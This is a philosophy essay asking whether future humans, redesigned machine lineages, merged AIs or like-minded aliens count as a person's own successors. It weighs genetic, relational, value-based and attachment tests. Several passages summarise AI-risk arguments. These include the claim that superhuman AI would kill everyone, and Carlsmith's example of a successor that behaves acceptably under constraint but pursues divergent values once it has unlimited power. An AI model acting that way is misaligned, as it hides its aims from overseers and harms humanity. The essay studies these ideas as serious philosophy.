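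Whether the genetic relation fades depends on where the DNA comes from. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Iterated in vitro reproduction and genetic orphans* considers a couple, Jack and Jill, whose embryos doctors breed with one another for several generations, adding small amounts of DNA from other people. Jill eventually gives birth to Jarvis. If, for illustration, outsiders supplied 2 per cent of the DNA in each generation, 67 per cent (0.98²⁰) would still come from Jack and Jill after twenty generations, about 33 per cent from each. Each share would fall below 20 per cent only after 46 generations. In an ordinary family, where each generation has children with unrelated partners, an ancestor's share falls below 20 per cent after three generations.

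The post argues that Jack and Jill might therefore be Jarvis's genetic parents. On some views, an early embryo is a colony of cells and not yet a human being, so it can't count as a generation between parent and child any more than a sperm can. The case of identical twins supports this. They arise when an early embryo splits in two and, on a plausible view, ceases to exist. Nobody thinks that this embryo was the twins' parent, or that the couple who conceived it are only their grandparents.

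In a comment on the post, Mertes objected that the couple's position might then depend on what happened to the intermediate embryos. If one of them grew into a person before doctors took the cells for the next generation, that person would become a genetic parent and the couple would no longer count as genetic parents. She compared this to a search for whoever meets most of the criteria, in which a better candidate can always displace the current one. Nozick's closest-continuer theory had the same difficulty with descent. Mertes suggested dropping the term "genetic parent" and speaking of "genetic contributors", whose rights and duties would depend on much more than genetics. The author agreed that genetic parenthood is probably not what matters morally, but thought that genetic contribution, which comes in degrees, might matter at least in the sense that prospective parents care about it.

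Sparrow concludes that the only reason to create a child by breeding embryos from embryos would be to give it better genes, since people use expensive fertility treatment mainly to have children who are genetically theirs, and this method would not give them that. He notes that Julian Savulescu, who believes that parents ought to have the best children they can, limits this duty to their own genetic offspring. Sparrow finds the limit unprincipled, because the child's welfare would be as good a reason to create an unrelated child. On an impartial view he is right. Savulescu's limit makes sense only if people have a partial reason to favour their own offspring, and a duty based on the child's welfare does not give them one.

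### Children with four genetic parents

Two rounds of in vitro gametogenesis would be enough to combine four people's DNA in one child. In *Multiplex parenting*, Palacios-González, Harris and Testa (2014) consider how several people might share genetic parenthood. If four people wanted to raise a child together, they could form two pairs, and each pair would conceive an embryo in the laboratory. Scientists would then make an egg from one embryo's stem cells and a sperm from the other's, and combine them. The child would get about a quarter of its DNA from each of the four. The review *In Vitro Gametogenesis in Oncofertility* likewise notes that two or more cycles could give an embryo more than two biological parents.

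Genetically, the four are in the same position as grandparents, but they would seem like parents because they planned the child together, caused it to exist and raised it. The number of contributors is an obstacle only if the 20 per cent threshold applies. With four people, each contributes 25 per cent, so all four are genetic parents if embryos do not count as intermediate individuals. With eight people and a third round, each contributes 12.5 per cent and the child has no genetic parents, even though the eight might want the child just as much and look after it just as well.

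Each of the four people chose the others and helps to raise the child, unlike Ada with C. If the child grew up to reject everything one of them believed in, it would still be that person's child, because that person helped to raise it, whereas Ada has no comparable history with C.

### How much editing a lineage can take

The percentage of DNA changed is a poor measure of how much a baby has changed. By an estimate that Palacios-González cites, 75 per cent of human DNA does not code for anything. Doctors could therefore replace a tenth of a baby's genome without affecting how its body works, and it would remain the same individual. But changing a single letter out of three billion can cause or prevent sickle-cell disease. One could give more weight to genes with larger effects, but someone would then have to decide which effects mattered, and they could not determine that from the genome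 alone.

Suppose doctors correct a disease gene in an embryo that Ada and her partner conceived. Nobody would think this makes the child any less theirs. Now suppose the doctors instead replace all the DNA in the fertilised egg with someone else's. Douglas and Devolder deny that Ada would be the genetic parent, because none of the child's genes come from hers. She could still carry the child, give birth to it and raise it, and it would be her child in these respects. The possible edits between these two cases form a range with no natural boundary, much like Parfit's Combined Spectrum.

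In a single generation, editing can remove the genetic relation without removing the others. Over many generations, it resembles the ordinary dilution of Ada's DNA, except that someone chooses what replaces that DNA. If Ada's grandchildren chose modest changes for their own children, the family's judgement would continue to shape later generations even as its DNA disappeared. If a company made the choices, it would gradually replace the family's influence as well as its genes, even if the percentage of edited DNA were the same.

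### Donor conception and adoption

An anonymous sperm donor has a direct genetic and causal relation to a child he may never meet, while an adoptive parent raises a child without either relation. On the common-sense view, adoptive parents have stronger reasons to care about the children they raise than donors have to care about their genetic offspring. If genes made a child one's own, the reverse would be true. Still, Sparrow notes that some donors later want to find their offspring and are distressed when they can't, and that some people born from anonymous donations feel harmed by not knowing who their genetic parents are.

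In *Family History* (2005), David Velleman argues from this sense of loss that it is wrong to create children who will be cut off from their genetic relatives. He claims that people learn who they are partly by seeing themselves in relatives who look, move and think like them, in ways that are easy to recognise but hard to describe. He adds that knowing where their family came from helps people make sense of their lives as part of a longer story. He distinguishes adoption, which finds a home for a child who already exists and needs one, from using an anonymous donor, which means knowingly creating a child who will lack something important.

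Sally Haslanger, a philosopher and adoptive mother, replied in *Family, Ancestry and Self* (2009). She accepts that knowing one's genetic relatives can be valuable, but denies that anyone needs to know them to develop a healthy identity. Children can recognise themselves in unrelated people. In her view, much of the distress comes from a culture that treats the biological nuclear family as the natural form and other families as deficient. If so, it would be better to change that culture than make moral rules that reinforce it. Sparrow reports that studies of adoption and donor conception support part of this reply, because children with loving social parents generally do well. But these studies do not refute Velleman, because a child can do well and still miss something of value.

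Velleman's argument is about what children gain from their ancestors, while Ada's question is what reason ancestors have to care about those who come after them. If he is right, she has a reason to leave letters and family records for her descendants, but that reason comes from their need to understand themselves. A stranger who held the records would have much the same reason to pass them on, so the argument does not show that Ada's relation to her descendants gives her a special reason to care about them.

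In *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child* (2016), Tina Rulli assumes for the sake of argument that people have a duty to adopt a child in need instead of creating a new one, and asks whether a preference for genetic children could override that duty. She examines eight reasons for the preference, including resemblance, love, a kind of immortality, the genetic connection itself and the wish to be pregnant. She argues that only the wish to be pregnant might be strong enough.

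The hope of immortality is especially weak, since many distant descendants inherit none of one's DNA. The wish for resemblance is more reasonable, but genetic children are often quite unlike their parents, and an adopted child can come to share the adoptive parents' interests and habits.

The preference could still have some value if Rulli is right, because a reason too weak to justify leaving a child without a family could justify something less harmful. If Ada prefers her descendants in A to the machines in B, she does not leave any existing orphan without a home, so the duty Rulli assumes does not count against her. But if a genetic tie is a weak reason even between a parent and child, it must be weaker still between Ada and people who have little or none of her DNA.

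Adoption shows that a child can be fully one's own without genetic descent. But adoptive parents make a child their own by looking after it for years, so humanity could not adopt the machines in B just by declaring them its own. The engineers who work closely with the first version might form this kind of relationship with it, if a relationship with it is possible. Ada could not, because she never encounters it.

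### Descendants one never meets

This difference matters on Niko Kolodny's account of partiality, developed in *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?* (2010) and related papers. He starts from the observation that some relationships, such as friendship, seem to give people reasons for special concern, while others, such as belonging to the same race, do not. On his account, friends have a history of encounters that matter in themselves. If someone helps Ada once, she has a reason to be grateful and to help in return. If she and a friend help each other for twenty years, the whole history gives her a similar but deeper and more lasting reason. Kolodny calls this similarity "resonance". People who merely belong to the same race have no such history to give them a reason of this kind.

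Ada has no shared history with anyone in A, B, C or D, so if shared history is the only source of partial reasons, she owes them only what she owes everyone. This account treats A and B alike, which counts against both Hanson and those who think blood alone settles the matter in A's favour.

A defender of descent can point to newborn babies. When her daughter was born, Ada had a strong reason to care for her, though they had almost no shared history. This may be because Ada had carried her for nine months, which is already a kind of history. But a father who was away during the pregnancy seems to have a similar reason, and he only helped create the child. Perhaps creating someone is enough to give a person reason to care for them, even without any later contact.

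If that is the explanation, it applies only to Ada's daughter, who will herself create the next generation. Sparrow makes a related point about embryos bred from embryos. He argues that a child could not reasonably blame its genetic grandparents for neglecting it, because the researchers who made the eggs and sperm came between them, just as parents ordinarily do. Other people's choices come between Ada and her great-grandchildren in the same way, and so do the choices of the designers who produce each new version of B.

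Ada's concern might still extend further through the people she knows. She has reason to care about what happens to her grandchild partly because her daughter will love that child, and her daughter will have a similar reason to care about the generation after. Each woman's reason depends on someone she knows. Once everyone who knew Ada has died, nobody is left for whose sake she could care about the next generation, so her concern for everyone born later needs some other basis.

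## Shared values as the test

Shared values could be a reason to care about future successors, because two people can want the same things without meeting. If Ada has spent years campaigning against cruelty to animals, she has reason to welcome anyone who will carry on the campaign, whenever they live and whoever their parents were. Philosophers who write about duties to posterity have used a version of this idea since the 1970s.

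### A community whose values change

Martin Golding argued in 1972 that we have obligations to future people because, and to the extent that, they belong to our moral community. Two familiar ways to form such a community are to make a contract and to benefit from one another's actions, but nobody born three hundred years from now can sign a contract with Ada or do anything for her. Agreement about what makes a life good could still connect her with people born then.

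*Justice and Future Generations*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, objects that Golding's account leads to an undesirable form of relativism. Suppose that Ada's society prizes piety, that its neighbour prizes free inquiry, and that the people of the year 2500 are freethinkers. The neighbour would then have a duty not to bury poison that would reach their water, and Ada's society would not, although the poison would do the same harm whoever buried it. This is a serious problem for a general theory of obligations. It matters less if shared values only give Ada partial reasons, because everyone would still have the same duty not to poison the water, and only her extra concern would depend on whether she shared those people's values.

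The political philosopher Avner de-Shalit, in *Why Posterity Matters* (1995), developed the idea of a community that extends over many generations. As evidence that people belong to such communities, he cites Christians baptising children as their ancestors did, parliaments opening with old ceremonies, and people honouring soldiers who died before they were born. But these customs connect people with the past, and someone can honour dead soldiers without feeling bound to anybody in the year 3000. The philosopher Norman Care had denied that we have any sense of a joint enterprise with future people. De-Shalit replies that writers on the environment express guilt about what we are leaving to our successors, and that science fiction shows how much the future interests us. Neither is strong evidence of a shared community, because people can feel guilty about harming strangers and be fascinated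 by them.

Partridge (2001), in *Future Generations*, explains that a group must meet at least one of three conditions to be a community in de-Shalit's sense: daily interaction, cultural interaction or moral similarity. People who never live at the same time cannot interact daily, but they can meet the other two conditions. Partridge's example is the United States Constitution. Its framers wrote it for posterity, and the Supreme Court still responds to what they wrote. Moral similarity requires Americans to share enough common ground to argue about how to interpret and amend the document, but not to agree on every moral question. This common ground changes over time, and de-Shalit accepts that people in the remote future may not belong to our community.

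He thinks that our positive obligations to provide people with resources then fade, while the negative obligation not to cause them enormous harm remains. People might listen if told to share coal with those who will live six or twelve generations from now, but he expects them to find the idea ridiculous if the beneficiaries will live in the year 3993.

As in the earlier model, only the top-up shrinks, but here it shrinks because values change. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, points out that on de-Shalit's view distance in time matters only to the extent that it comes with weaker membership of the community. A society that kept the same outlook for a thousand years would therefore remain in Ada's community, while one that changed its outlook within a decade could leave it. For the machine lineage in B, the top-up depends on how far the redesigns depart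 from Ada's outlook, not on when they happen.

### Three versions of the test

Ada and a successor could agree in at least three ways:

- Present agreement: the successor now wants for its own sake what Ada now wants for its own sake.
- Reflective agreement: they would want the same things if each learned the relevant facts, heard the arguments and thought them through.
- Agreement in method: they revise their values in the same way, for instance by listening to objections, even if they reach different conclusions.

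De-Shalit's idea of moral similarity is closest to agreement in method. He insists that members must be free to criticise the community's values, try to change them, and leave if dissatisfied.

The three versions of the test lead to different conclusions about who counts as a descendant. Aristotle defended slavery, which nearly everyone now rejects. A machine that copied all of Ada's opinions would raise the opposite problem, because it would agree with her completely and could never change its mind.

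| Version | Aristotle and a modern opponent of slavery | Ada and a machine fixed on her present opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Present agreement | No | Yes |
| Reflective agreement | Yes, if good arguments would have persuaded him | Only if her opinions would survive her own reflection |
| Agreement in method | Yes, if both respond to argument | No, because she can change her mind |

They also behave differently over a hundred redesigns. Present agreement fades if each redesign changes a few values, but reflective agreement need not. Let R(v) be the values that someone who starts with values v would reach on reflection. A redesign that changes v to v′ does no damage to reflective agreement as long as

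R(v) = R(v′).

If every redesign meets this condition, the last version may share few of Ada's opinions and yet agree completely with what she would think on reflection. Reflection is then like walking downhill in a valley, where everyone reaches the same river wherever they start. But a single redesign that carries the lineage over the ridge into the next valley would destroy the agreement. That redesign could be very small, because two points on either side of a ridge can be close together.

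A method of revising values can also drift if each version changes it slightly. Even if the method never changes, Ada can take only limited comfort in that, because people who reason equally well from different starting points may reach very different values.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson argues that we should expect our biological descendants to fail a strict test of shared values as well. He assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and habits, even without AI. If this change comes soon enough, they will live alongside us and be more powerful than we are.

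*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases several of Hanson's conversations on the subject, including some figures. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, but a few hundred years ago doubling took 1,000 years. If values change by a fixed amount with each doubling, ten doublings' worth of change would have taken 10,000 years at the old rate and would take 150 years now. At fifty times the present rate, it would take three years, and Ada could live to see people as foreign to her as she would be to someone from the distant past.

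This calculation assumes that values keep moving away from where they started, but they can also move back. In the same conversations, Hanson says that farming societies replaced foragers' values with an emphasis on hierarchy and obedience, and that growing wealth is now reversing part of this change. If so, some of Ada's distant descendants might be closer to her in values than her grandchildren.

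In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises their reasoning roughly as follows. Even if you know how selection or training shaped a mind, you can predict little about what it will want in new conditions. Nobody would have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy sucralose or sex with contraception. So nobody can predict what powerful AIs will want, and most things they could want would lead them to kill us. Joy and other valuable states of mind are also rare, so the AIs would probably lack them.

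Hanson replies that this argument would also apply to human descendants, because selection and training will change them too. He divides all future creatures into a small group, "us", and a large group, "them". If nobody can predict what the large group will want, the same reasoning implies that it will kill the small one, and that we must therefore prevent any large group that has changed from ever existing. He also doubts that happiness is rare and that past training predicts nothing about later wants. Nor does he accept that all our influence must come early, since people could keep rewarding and correcting behaviour for a long time.

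The reply works against anyone who argues only from the fact that selection or training will change a mind, but not against someone who claims that AIs will start further from us or that their values can vary more widely. Hanson says he sees much less difference in pliability between humans and AIs than others do, but he does not try to settle this empirical question there. Two of his readers disagreed about how much selection lets us predict. One argued that the taste for sucralose was predictable, because evolution gave us sugar detectors only as precise as they needed to be. The other replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way.

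Against the test of shared values, Hanson's point has the following form:

1. A successor is Ada's own only if it shares her present values closely.
2. Human values have changed greatly and will go on changing.
3. So her remote biological descendants will not share her present values closely.
4. So they will not be her own.

Someone who finds the conclusion absurd has to give up the first step or dispute the second. Grace disputed the second.

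### Grace's appeal to core values

The AI researcher Katja Grace posted a recording of her conversation with Hanson, *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*. In Lantz's paraphrase, she suggests that the values that change most are instrumental, held as means to something else, while core values such as experiencing happiness have hardly changed. Hanson replies that ancient people did not care much about happiness compared with us. He adds that people often can't tell which of their own goals are basic, such as whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse, so it is hard for them to say that an AI has these goals the wrong way round.

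Grace answers that she can recognise a bad outcome without a full theory of her own values. For example, a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows would lack whatever she cares about. When Hanson asks what is missing, she points to experience. She thinks an agent that enjoys what it does differs from one that merely computes a score, even if they behave alike. Hanson thinks experience would be cheap to include in AIs if customers wanted it. Grace doubts that adding conscious joy would be so easy, and suspects that people might prefer some machines without it.

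Hanson's best argument in the conversation is that he knows of no principle for deciding how broadly to describe what one values. Someone who likes a song might not mind losing it as long as people still like hip hop. They might not mind losing hip hop if there is still music, or losing music if there is still something complex and difficult that takes skill and that people enjoy. Grace replies that you have a reason to preserve whatever you in fact value, and she distinguishes liking broccoli, which she would not mind losing, from eating food she enjoys.

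The result of the test depends largely on how abstractly a person describes her values, though Grace is right that no one needs a general principle to care about music. If Ada describes her values as a love of particular songs and causes, few of her great-grandchildren in A will share them. If she describes them as a love of "beauty and fairness", most of her great-grandchildren will share them, but so may the machines in B and the civilisation in D. Any description abstract enough to include all her remote descendants may therefore include many successors unrelated to her.

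The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, defends a middle position. He thinks an average ancient Egyptian or Greek would, after some initial shock, approve of our long lives and good houses and, on reflection, of most of our attitudes. Hanson lists things they might mind, such as our neglect of their gods and family lineages, our lack of respect for elders and our promiscuity. Mowshowitz answers that many of the old attitudes served a practical purpose. People who worshipped Apollo for what he could do for them might stop once they learned that worshipping him did not work. Mowshowitz would be mostly content, though not delighted, with a galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC, and he attributes this to features of biological humans.

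If that is right, reflective agreement should last longer in A than in B, because human descendants inherit a human body and brain. One reader of Grace's post thought that the human brain also explains why upbringing works on children and might fail on an AI. Hanson, however, finds even the range of values that human minds can hold terrifying.

### Would drift be acceptable if it were inevitable?

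Hanson accepts that his descendants will be very strange. According to Lantz, he would rather civilisation spread to the stars with unfamiliar values than stay in the solar system and decay because people feared change.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds some of Hanson's case implausible but thinks he has identified a real discomfort about controlling the values of those who come later. Carlsmith first grants the claim about drift and supposes that, even without AI, human values would change until our descendants were like "paperclippers" to us. A paperclipper is an imaginary agent that wants only to turn the universe into paperclips, and it stands for any successor whose world would contain nothing we value. If Ada cares about what the future contains, this prospect gives her more reason to influence the future. Hanson's premises make drift worse from her point of view, so he needs a separate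 argument that she should accept it.

One such argument is that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values in advance. Carlsmith answers that whether we are glad is the wrong question, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them did not give them different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. The better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made our values more Greek. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery is wrong, then preventing later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

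Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he thinks argument has had little to do with how values change. If competition and accident produced the changes, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection, and it is unclear why we should follow their example and leave the future alone. If they had no right to interfere, whatever they would have thought of the result, that is a reason for restraint but not a reason to count later people as one's descendants.

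You can also influence the future without brainwashing anybody. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. You divert the boulder towards another button, which will create Bill, who believes in following moral duties. You have not altered Sally's mind, because she never exists. The case is more like Ada's vote on which machines a company may build than like retraining a machine that already has its own values.

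The hope of further moral progress is another reason to go slowly. One reader of Grace's post thought that people might learn to judge which changes in values are good, and that with a billion years ahead, it was worth spending more than the next ten years trying. In the conversation with Hanson, Grace had asked about delaying change to get more control, and Hanson thought delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run.

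### How strict the test can be

Under the test of reflective agreement, Ada's great-grandchildren still count as her descendants only if people's values converge when they reflect. Carlsmith calls this convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and he shows what follows if it doesn't hold.

The problem is that small differences in values can produce large differences in outcomes when someone pursues them with great power. Suppose Ada values a world by multiplying its joy by its variety, and has ten units of resources to divide between the two. She spends five on each, which gives a value of 25. A successor cares only about joy. While circumstances force it to spend at least four units on each, it spends six on joy and four on variety, which Ada values at 24, or 96 per cent of the best result. Its behaviour in these ordinary conditions gives almost no sign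 that, once it can do as it likes, it will spend all ten units on joy and produce a world she values at zero.

The example works whether or not the successor is a machine. Yudkowsky has suggested that a future without boredom, in which minds repeat one perfect experience forever, would be worthless, but Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with it. People who believe in maximising pleasure might disagree slightly about which state is the most pleasant, and each would then want to fill the galaxies with something the others regard as second-rate. Even Ada's own values may change a little if she reads a book or falls in love, and on a strict enough test she would then have to regard her later self as a stranger.

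Carlsmith rejects this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than a paperclipper would, and that we should be wary of judging anyone by what they would do with unlimited power. Small disagreements are less dangerous in a civilisation where many parties hold power than in one with a single ruler. Ada's great-grandchildren could therefore differ from her a good deal without ruining everything she cares about.

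The test still faces a dilemma. If reflection leads every capable mind to the same values, then A, B, C and D all pass once they have reflected, and shared values give Ada no reason to prefer one over another. If reflection leads minds in many directions, hardly anyone shares Ada's values exactly. The test picks out humans only if a common human nature makes people's values converge while those of machines and aliens do not. This may be true, but then biological descent matters to Ada only as evidence of shared values.

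Two people can share a value in one sense and still want different outcomes. Two complete egoists have the same principle, but one wants everything for Bob and the other wants everything for Sally. Parental love is similar. If Ada wants her own children to flourish and a stranger wants the stranger's children to flourish, the two could still fight over the last food. Sharing this kind of value with Ada doesn't make someone likely to carry on what she wants. The test works best for aims that don't refer to the person who has them, such as reducing cruelty.

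### Merging two sets of values

The merger in C raises the question of how one successor could serve two parties. A simple way is to score each possible plan from 0 to 100 by each party's values and then maximise a weighted sum:

U_C = *w*U_A + (1 − *w*)U_R.

Here U_A is the score for Ada's side, U_R is the score for the rival lineage, and *w* is the weight C gives Ada's side. Suppose her side wants forests, the rival wants computers, and the weights are equal.

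| Plan | Ada's side | Rival | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When there is room in space** | | | |
| Spend nearly everything on forests | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Spend nearly everything on computers | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Forests on Earth, computers in space | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **When both need the same land** | | | |
| Forest everywhere | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Computers everywhere | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Divide the land | 40 | 40 | 40 |

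When there is room in space, C chooses the plan that gives each side 90, and Ada has little to complain about. If only Earth is available, dividing the land scores just 40 for each side, perhaps because large animals need unbroken forest. C will then never divide it, whatever the weights, because one of the extreme plans always has a weighted sum of at least 50. Since a weighted sum doesn't account for how evenly the benefits are distributed, a rival weight of 0.51 is enough for C to cover everything with computers and leave Ada's side with nothing, even though her values have a weight of 0.49.

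Doubling all the rival's scores has the same effect on C's choices as doubling the rival's weight, and there is no obvious common unit for measuring how much two lineages care. If their values are exactly opposite and have equal weights, they cancel out, as in Parfit's fusion.

In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that weights should shift over time if the two parties have different beliefs as well as different values. He considered policies that are efficient by the parties' own lights, so that no other policy would look better to one of them without looking worse to the other. The reasoning is easiest to follow when C will make a single observation *o* before it acts. Each side judges a policy in advance by its own expectations, and these are averages over the possible observations, weighted by the probabilities that the side gives them. C therefore does best if, after seeing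 *o*, it maximises

*w*P_A(*o*)E_A[U_A | *o*] + (1 − *w*)P_R(*o*)E_R[U_R | *o*].

P_A(*o*) is the probability Ada's side gave to the observation, and E_A[U_A | *o*] is the score her side would expect after learning of it. The rival's terms are defined the same way. In effect, C multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side gave to what happened, so the side that predicted better gains influence.

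Suppose a probe is looking for water on a distant planet. Ada's side thinks there is an 80 per cent chance it will find some, and the rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. The weights start equal. If the probe finds water, they become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of four to one in favour of Ada's side, and C covers the disputed land with forest. If the probe finds nothing, the ratio is four to one against her side, and C covers the land with computers. Both sides would accept this arrangement in advance, because each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 100, an expected score of 80, while tossing a coin for the land offers only 50. If the losing side is equally wrong a second time, its share of the total weight falls to 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

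So C could start out giving Ada's values half the weight and end up almost ignoring them because her side was wrong about planets, even if no one cheated or redesigned C. The makers of C could prevent this by guaranteeing each side a minimum, although both sides would then give up a bet that each expects to win. Ada is not there to ask for this guarantee. She would have to know how C responds to evidence and what the world is like, as well as which values went into it, to judge by shared values whether it counts as her descendant.

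### Like-minded aliens and estranged grandchildren

Suppose Ada's grandson has broken with the family and rejects nearly everything she believes in, while the aliens in D agree with her about cruelty, knowledge and art. If shared values are all that matters, the aliens count as her descendants more than he does. A pure values test has to give this result because it treats inherited agreement and coincidental agreement the same.

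Few grandparents would accept this ranking, and calling them sentimental does not answer their objection. Shared values give Ada a reason to want D to have influence, because D will use it to promote what she values. But that reason would disappear if the aliens lost all power to affect anything she cares about, and she would then owe them only what she owes to strangers. By contrast, she might care more about her grandson if he lost all his power. The test seems to identify allies, who are worth having but are not necessarily descendants.

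People who study AI have argued about how good a future run by such strangers would be. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an AI that did not share its makers' values could still be a good successor. He separated this from the question of whether the AI deserves moral concern. He also suggested that it might be reasonable to hand the world to another civilisation if it would have done the same for us. This reason rests on reciprocity, so it could apply to aliens whose tastes differed from Ada's, provided they would have done the same.

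Soares is much less hopeful about machines. In passages Hanson quotes from Soares's book with Yudkowsky, the two write that most powerful AIs built with anything like present methods would not choose a future "full of happy, free people". They think a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe, but only if somebody carefully built it to. Soares and Rob Bensinger had earlier expected futures run by evolved aliens to go better, on the whole, than futures run by misaligned AI. On their view, D could deserve more trust than B, even though B learned from human texts and D has never heard of humans.

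This is a judgement about who would use the future well, and Ada can accept it without deciding whom to love. She might reasonably prefer that the aliens, not her grandson, govern a distant galaxy. She could still leave him the house, worry about his health and hope he will write. The aliens' agreement with her about cruelty, knowledge and art would give her no reason to do any of this for them.

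## Attachment to family, species and tradition

Ada worries about her estranged grandson because she is attached to him. A stranger with the same qualities, or better ones, could not take his place. People also become attached to families, species, religions and branches of mathematics. If attachment can make successors one's own, Ada can count as hers those who carry on something she already loves, even if they don't share her DNA or her opinions.

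The philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed this idea in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). He distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it. Ada may believe that her neighbour's antique rug is as fine as the one her own family has owned for generations. But if she values the family rug, moth holes in it will upset her, and she will see reasons to look after it that she doesn't have for her neighbour's. Scheffler thinks that nobody can value something in this way before it exists, because attachment requires acquaintance. Ada can't yet be attached to a great-great-grandchild, but she can be attached to humanity or to philosophy, and wanting these to last means wanting there to be people who will continue them.

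### Scheffler's four reasons

Scheffler finds four kinds of reason for caring about future generations, which he calls reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. He had human generations in mind, but one can ask whether each reason could also apply to the machines in B.

Reasons of love come from love of humanity. Someone who loves humanity would grieve at its extinction, as she would at the death of a person she loved. Scheffler quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wanted the human adventure to continue, and to be continued by animals descended from members of his own species rather than by any creatures that fitted some description. B fails this condition, no matter how human its behaviour is. Wallace understands the object of this love less biologically, as a species that has long sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings. B could sustain some of those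 meanings. But Wallace adds that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on human limitations, and that changing those limitations too much might make the activities lose their value. A marathon, for example, would mean little to beings who never tire. On this view, improving B by redesigning it could weaken Ada's tie to it.

Reasons of interest arise because many activities would lose their point if humanity were about to end. Scheffler's example is P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people everywhere become infertile. He thinks most of us would find this prospect unbearably depressing, and that research on cancer or earthquake-safe bridges would seem less worthwhile. B could restore the point of some projects. A mathematician might be glad to leave it an unsolved problem, but B has no cells, so it would have no use for a cure for cancer.

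Reasons of valuation concern the other things people value, such as singing, jokes, friendship and family celebrations, which would disappear with humanity. B could store every song ever recorded, but if no version of B could enjoy music, nobody would be left to value the songs.

Reasons of reciprocity rest on the fact that future people depend on us for a habitable planet and we depend on them to give our activities a point. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, find it unclear how this mutual dependence produces a reason, and suspect that love is the foundation of the other three kinds of reason. *Why we need future generations* gives an economic account instead, on which people can maintain a forward-looking economy that preserves its capital only because others will come after them. Machines might also fill that role by buying what Ada's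 pension fund has to sell, but being useful trading partners would not make them her descendants.

Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, separates descent from culture with two stories. In one, aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary and raise their descendants to know nothing of Earth. In the other, the last generation of an infertile humanity meets shipwrecked aliens who eagerly take up human culture, debating whether Hamlet was mad and helping a man with his bottle cap collection. Crocker thinks that most of Scheffler's reasons for caring about future generations depend on shared culture rather than descent.

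| Reason | Descendants of the kidnapped humans | Aliens who take up human culture | The machines in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Perhaps | No, if it means love of the species | Only if "humanity" includes more than the species |
| Interest | No | Yes | For projects that machines can continue |
| Valuation | No | Yes | If they can value anything |
| Reciprocity | No | Yes | Weakly |

Crocker thinks that, for artificial successors, almost everything depends on whether machines can be conscious. Scheffler's own position is stricter. He cares about a chain of generations in which each produces the next in the familiar way, so B would be excluded because of how it reproduces. But he also denies that any particular family line matters, including one's own. If he is right, Ada has no special reason to want future people to descend from her daughter rather than from her neighbour's.

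In her review of Scheffler's book, Greaves objects that much of his account describes what people already care about without showing why they should care about it. If Ada asks why she should worry about future generations and is told that she loves humanity, she can ask why she should love humanity. Scheffler can answer that humanity is worth loving and that people who love something worthwhile have reasons that others lack. This is a fair answer if the reasons are partial, but it means that an engineer who has grown attached to B may have a reason to care about its future that Ada lacks, even if neither has made a mistake.

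### Keeping what one has

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things instead of replacing them with more valuable ones. Suppose Ada can either add something worth 5 units to the world at no cost, or destroy something worth 5 to make something worth 10. The world gains 5 units either way, so someone who only wants to maximise value has no preference. Cohen thinks there is reason to regret the destruction, because a person who happily swaps a fine statue for a slightly better one has valued the first only for the beauty it contained.

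He describes two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value in it. A person may value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. The first kind of reason does not depend on who she is, so if humanity is worth keeping as the particular thing it is, an alien visitor has reason to keep it too. Only the second kind is partial and could make a successor Ada's own.

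Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that All Souls College in Oxford admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and that its members could still reverse the changes. A conservative would surely want to reverse them, but a principle that protects whatever valuable things now exist gives some reason to preserve the record label and none to restore the old college. The principle would similarly favour a machine lineage that had already replaced humanity, and after each redesign it would favour the latest version.

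Nebel proposes that we should preserve beings whose lives can go well or badly, out of concern for their own good. This protects Ada's daughter and would protect a conscious machine that exists today. It gives Ada no reason to prefer A to B, because no members of either exist yet. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. That would give humanity an advantage over a newly built successor, but the advantage would shrink as the successor acquired a history of its own.

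### Siding with one's species

Bernard Williams defended attachment to the human species in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Critics call a preference for humans "speciesism" and compare it to racism and sexism. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) reconstructs Williams's reply to them as follows.

1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it.
2. People who favour humans therefore don't have to claim that humans are more important absolutely. They need only claim that humans matter more *to us*.
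3. Critics would base moral concern on properties such as sentience or rationality instead. If they say that these properties count because we value them, the reply is that we value being human too. If they say that these properties are simply better, they have brought back the universe's point of view.
4. So concern for humans as humans has no weaker a foundation than what the critics propose.

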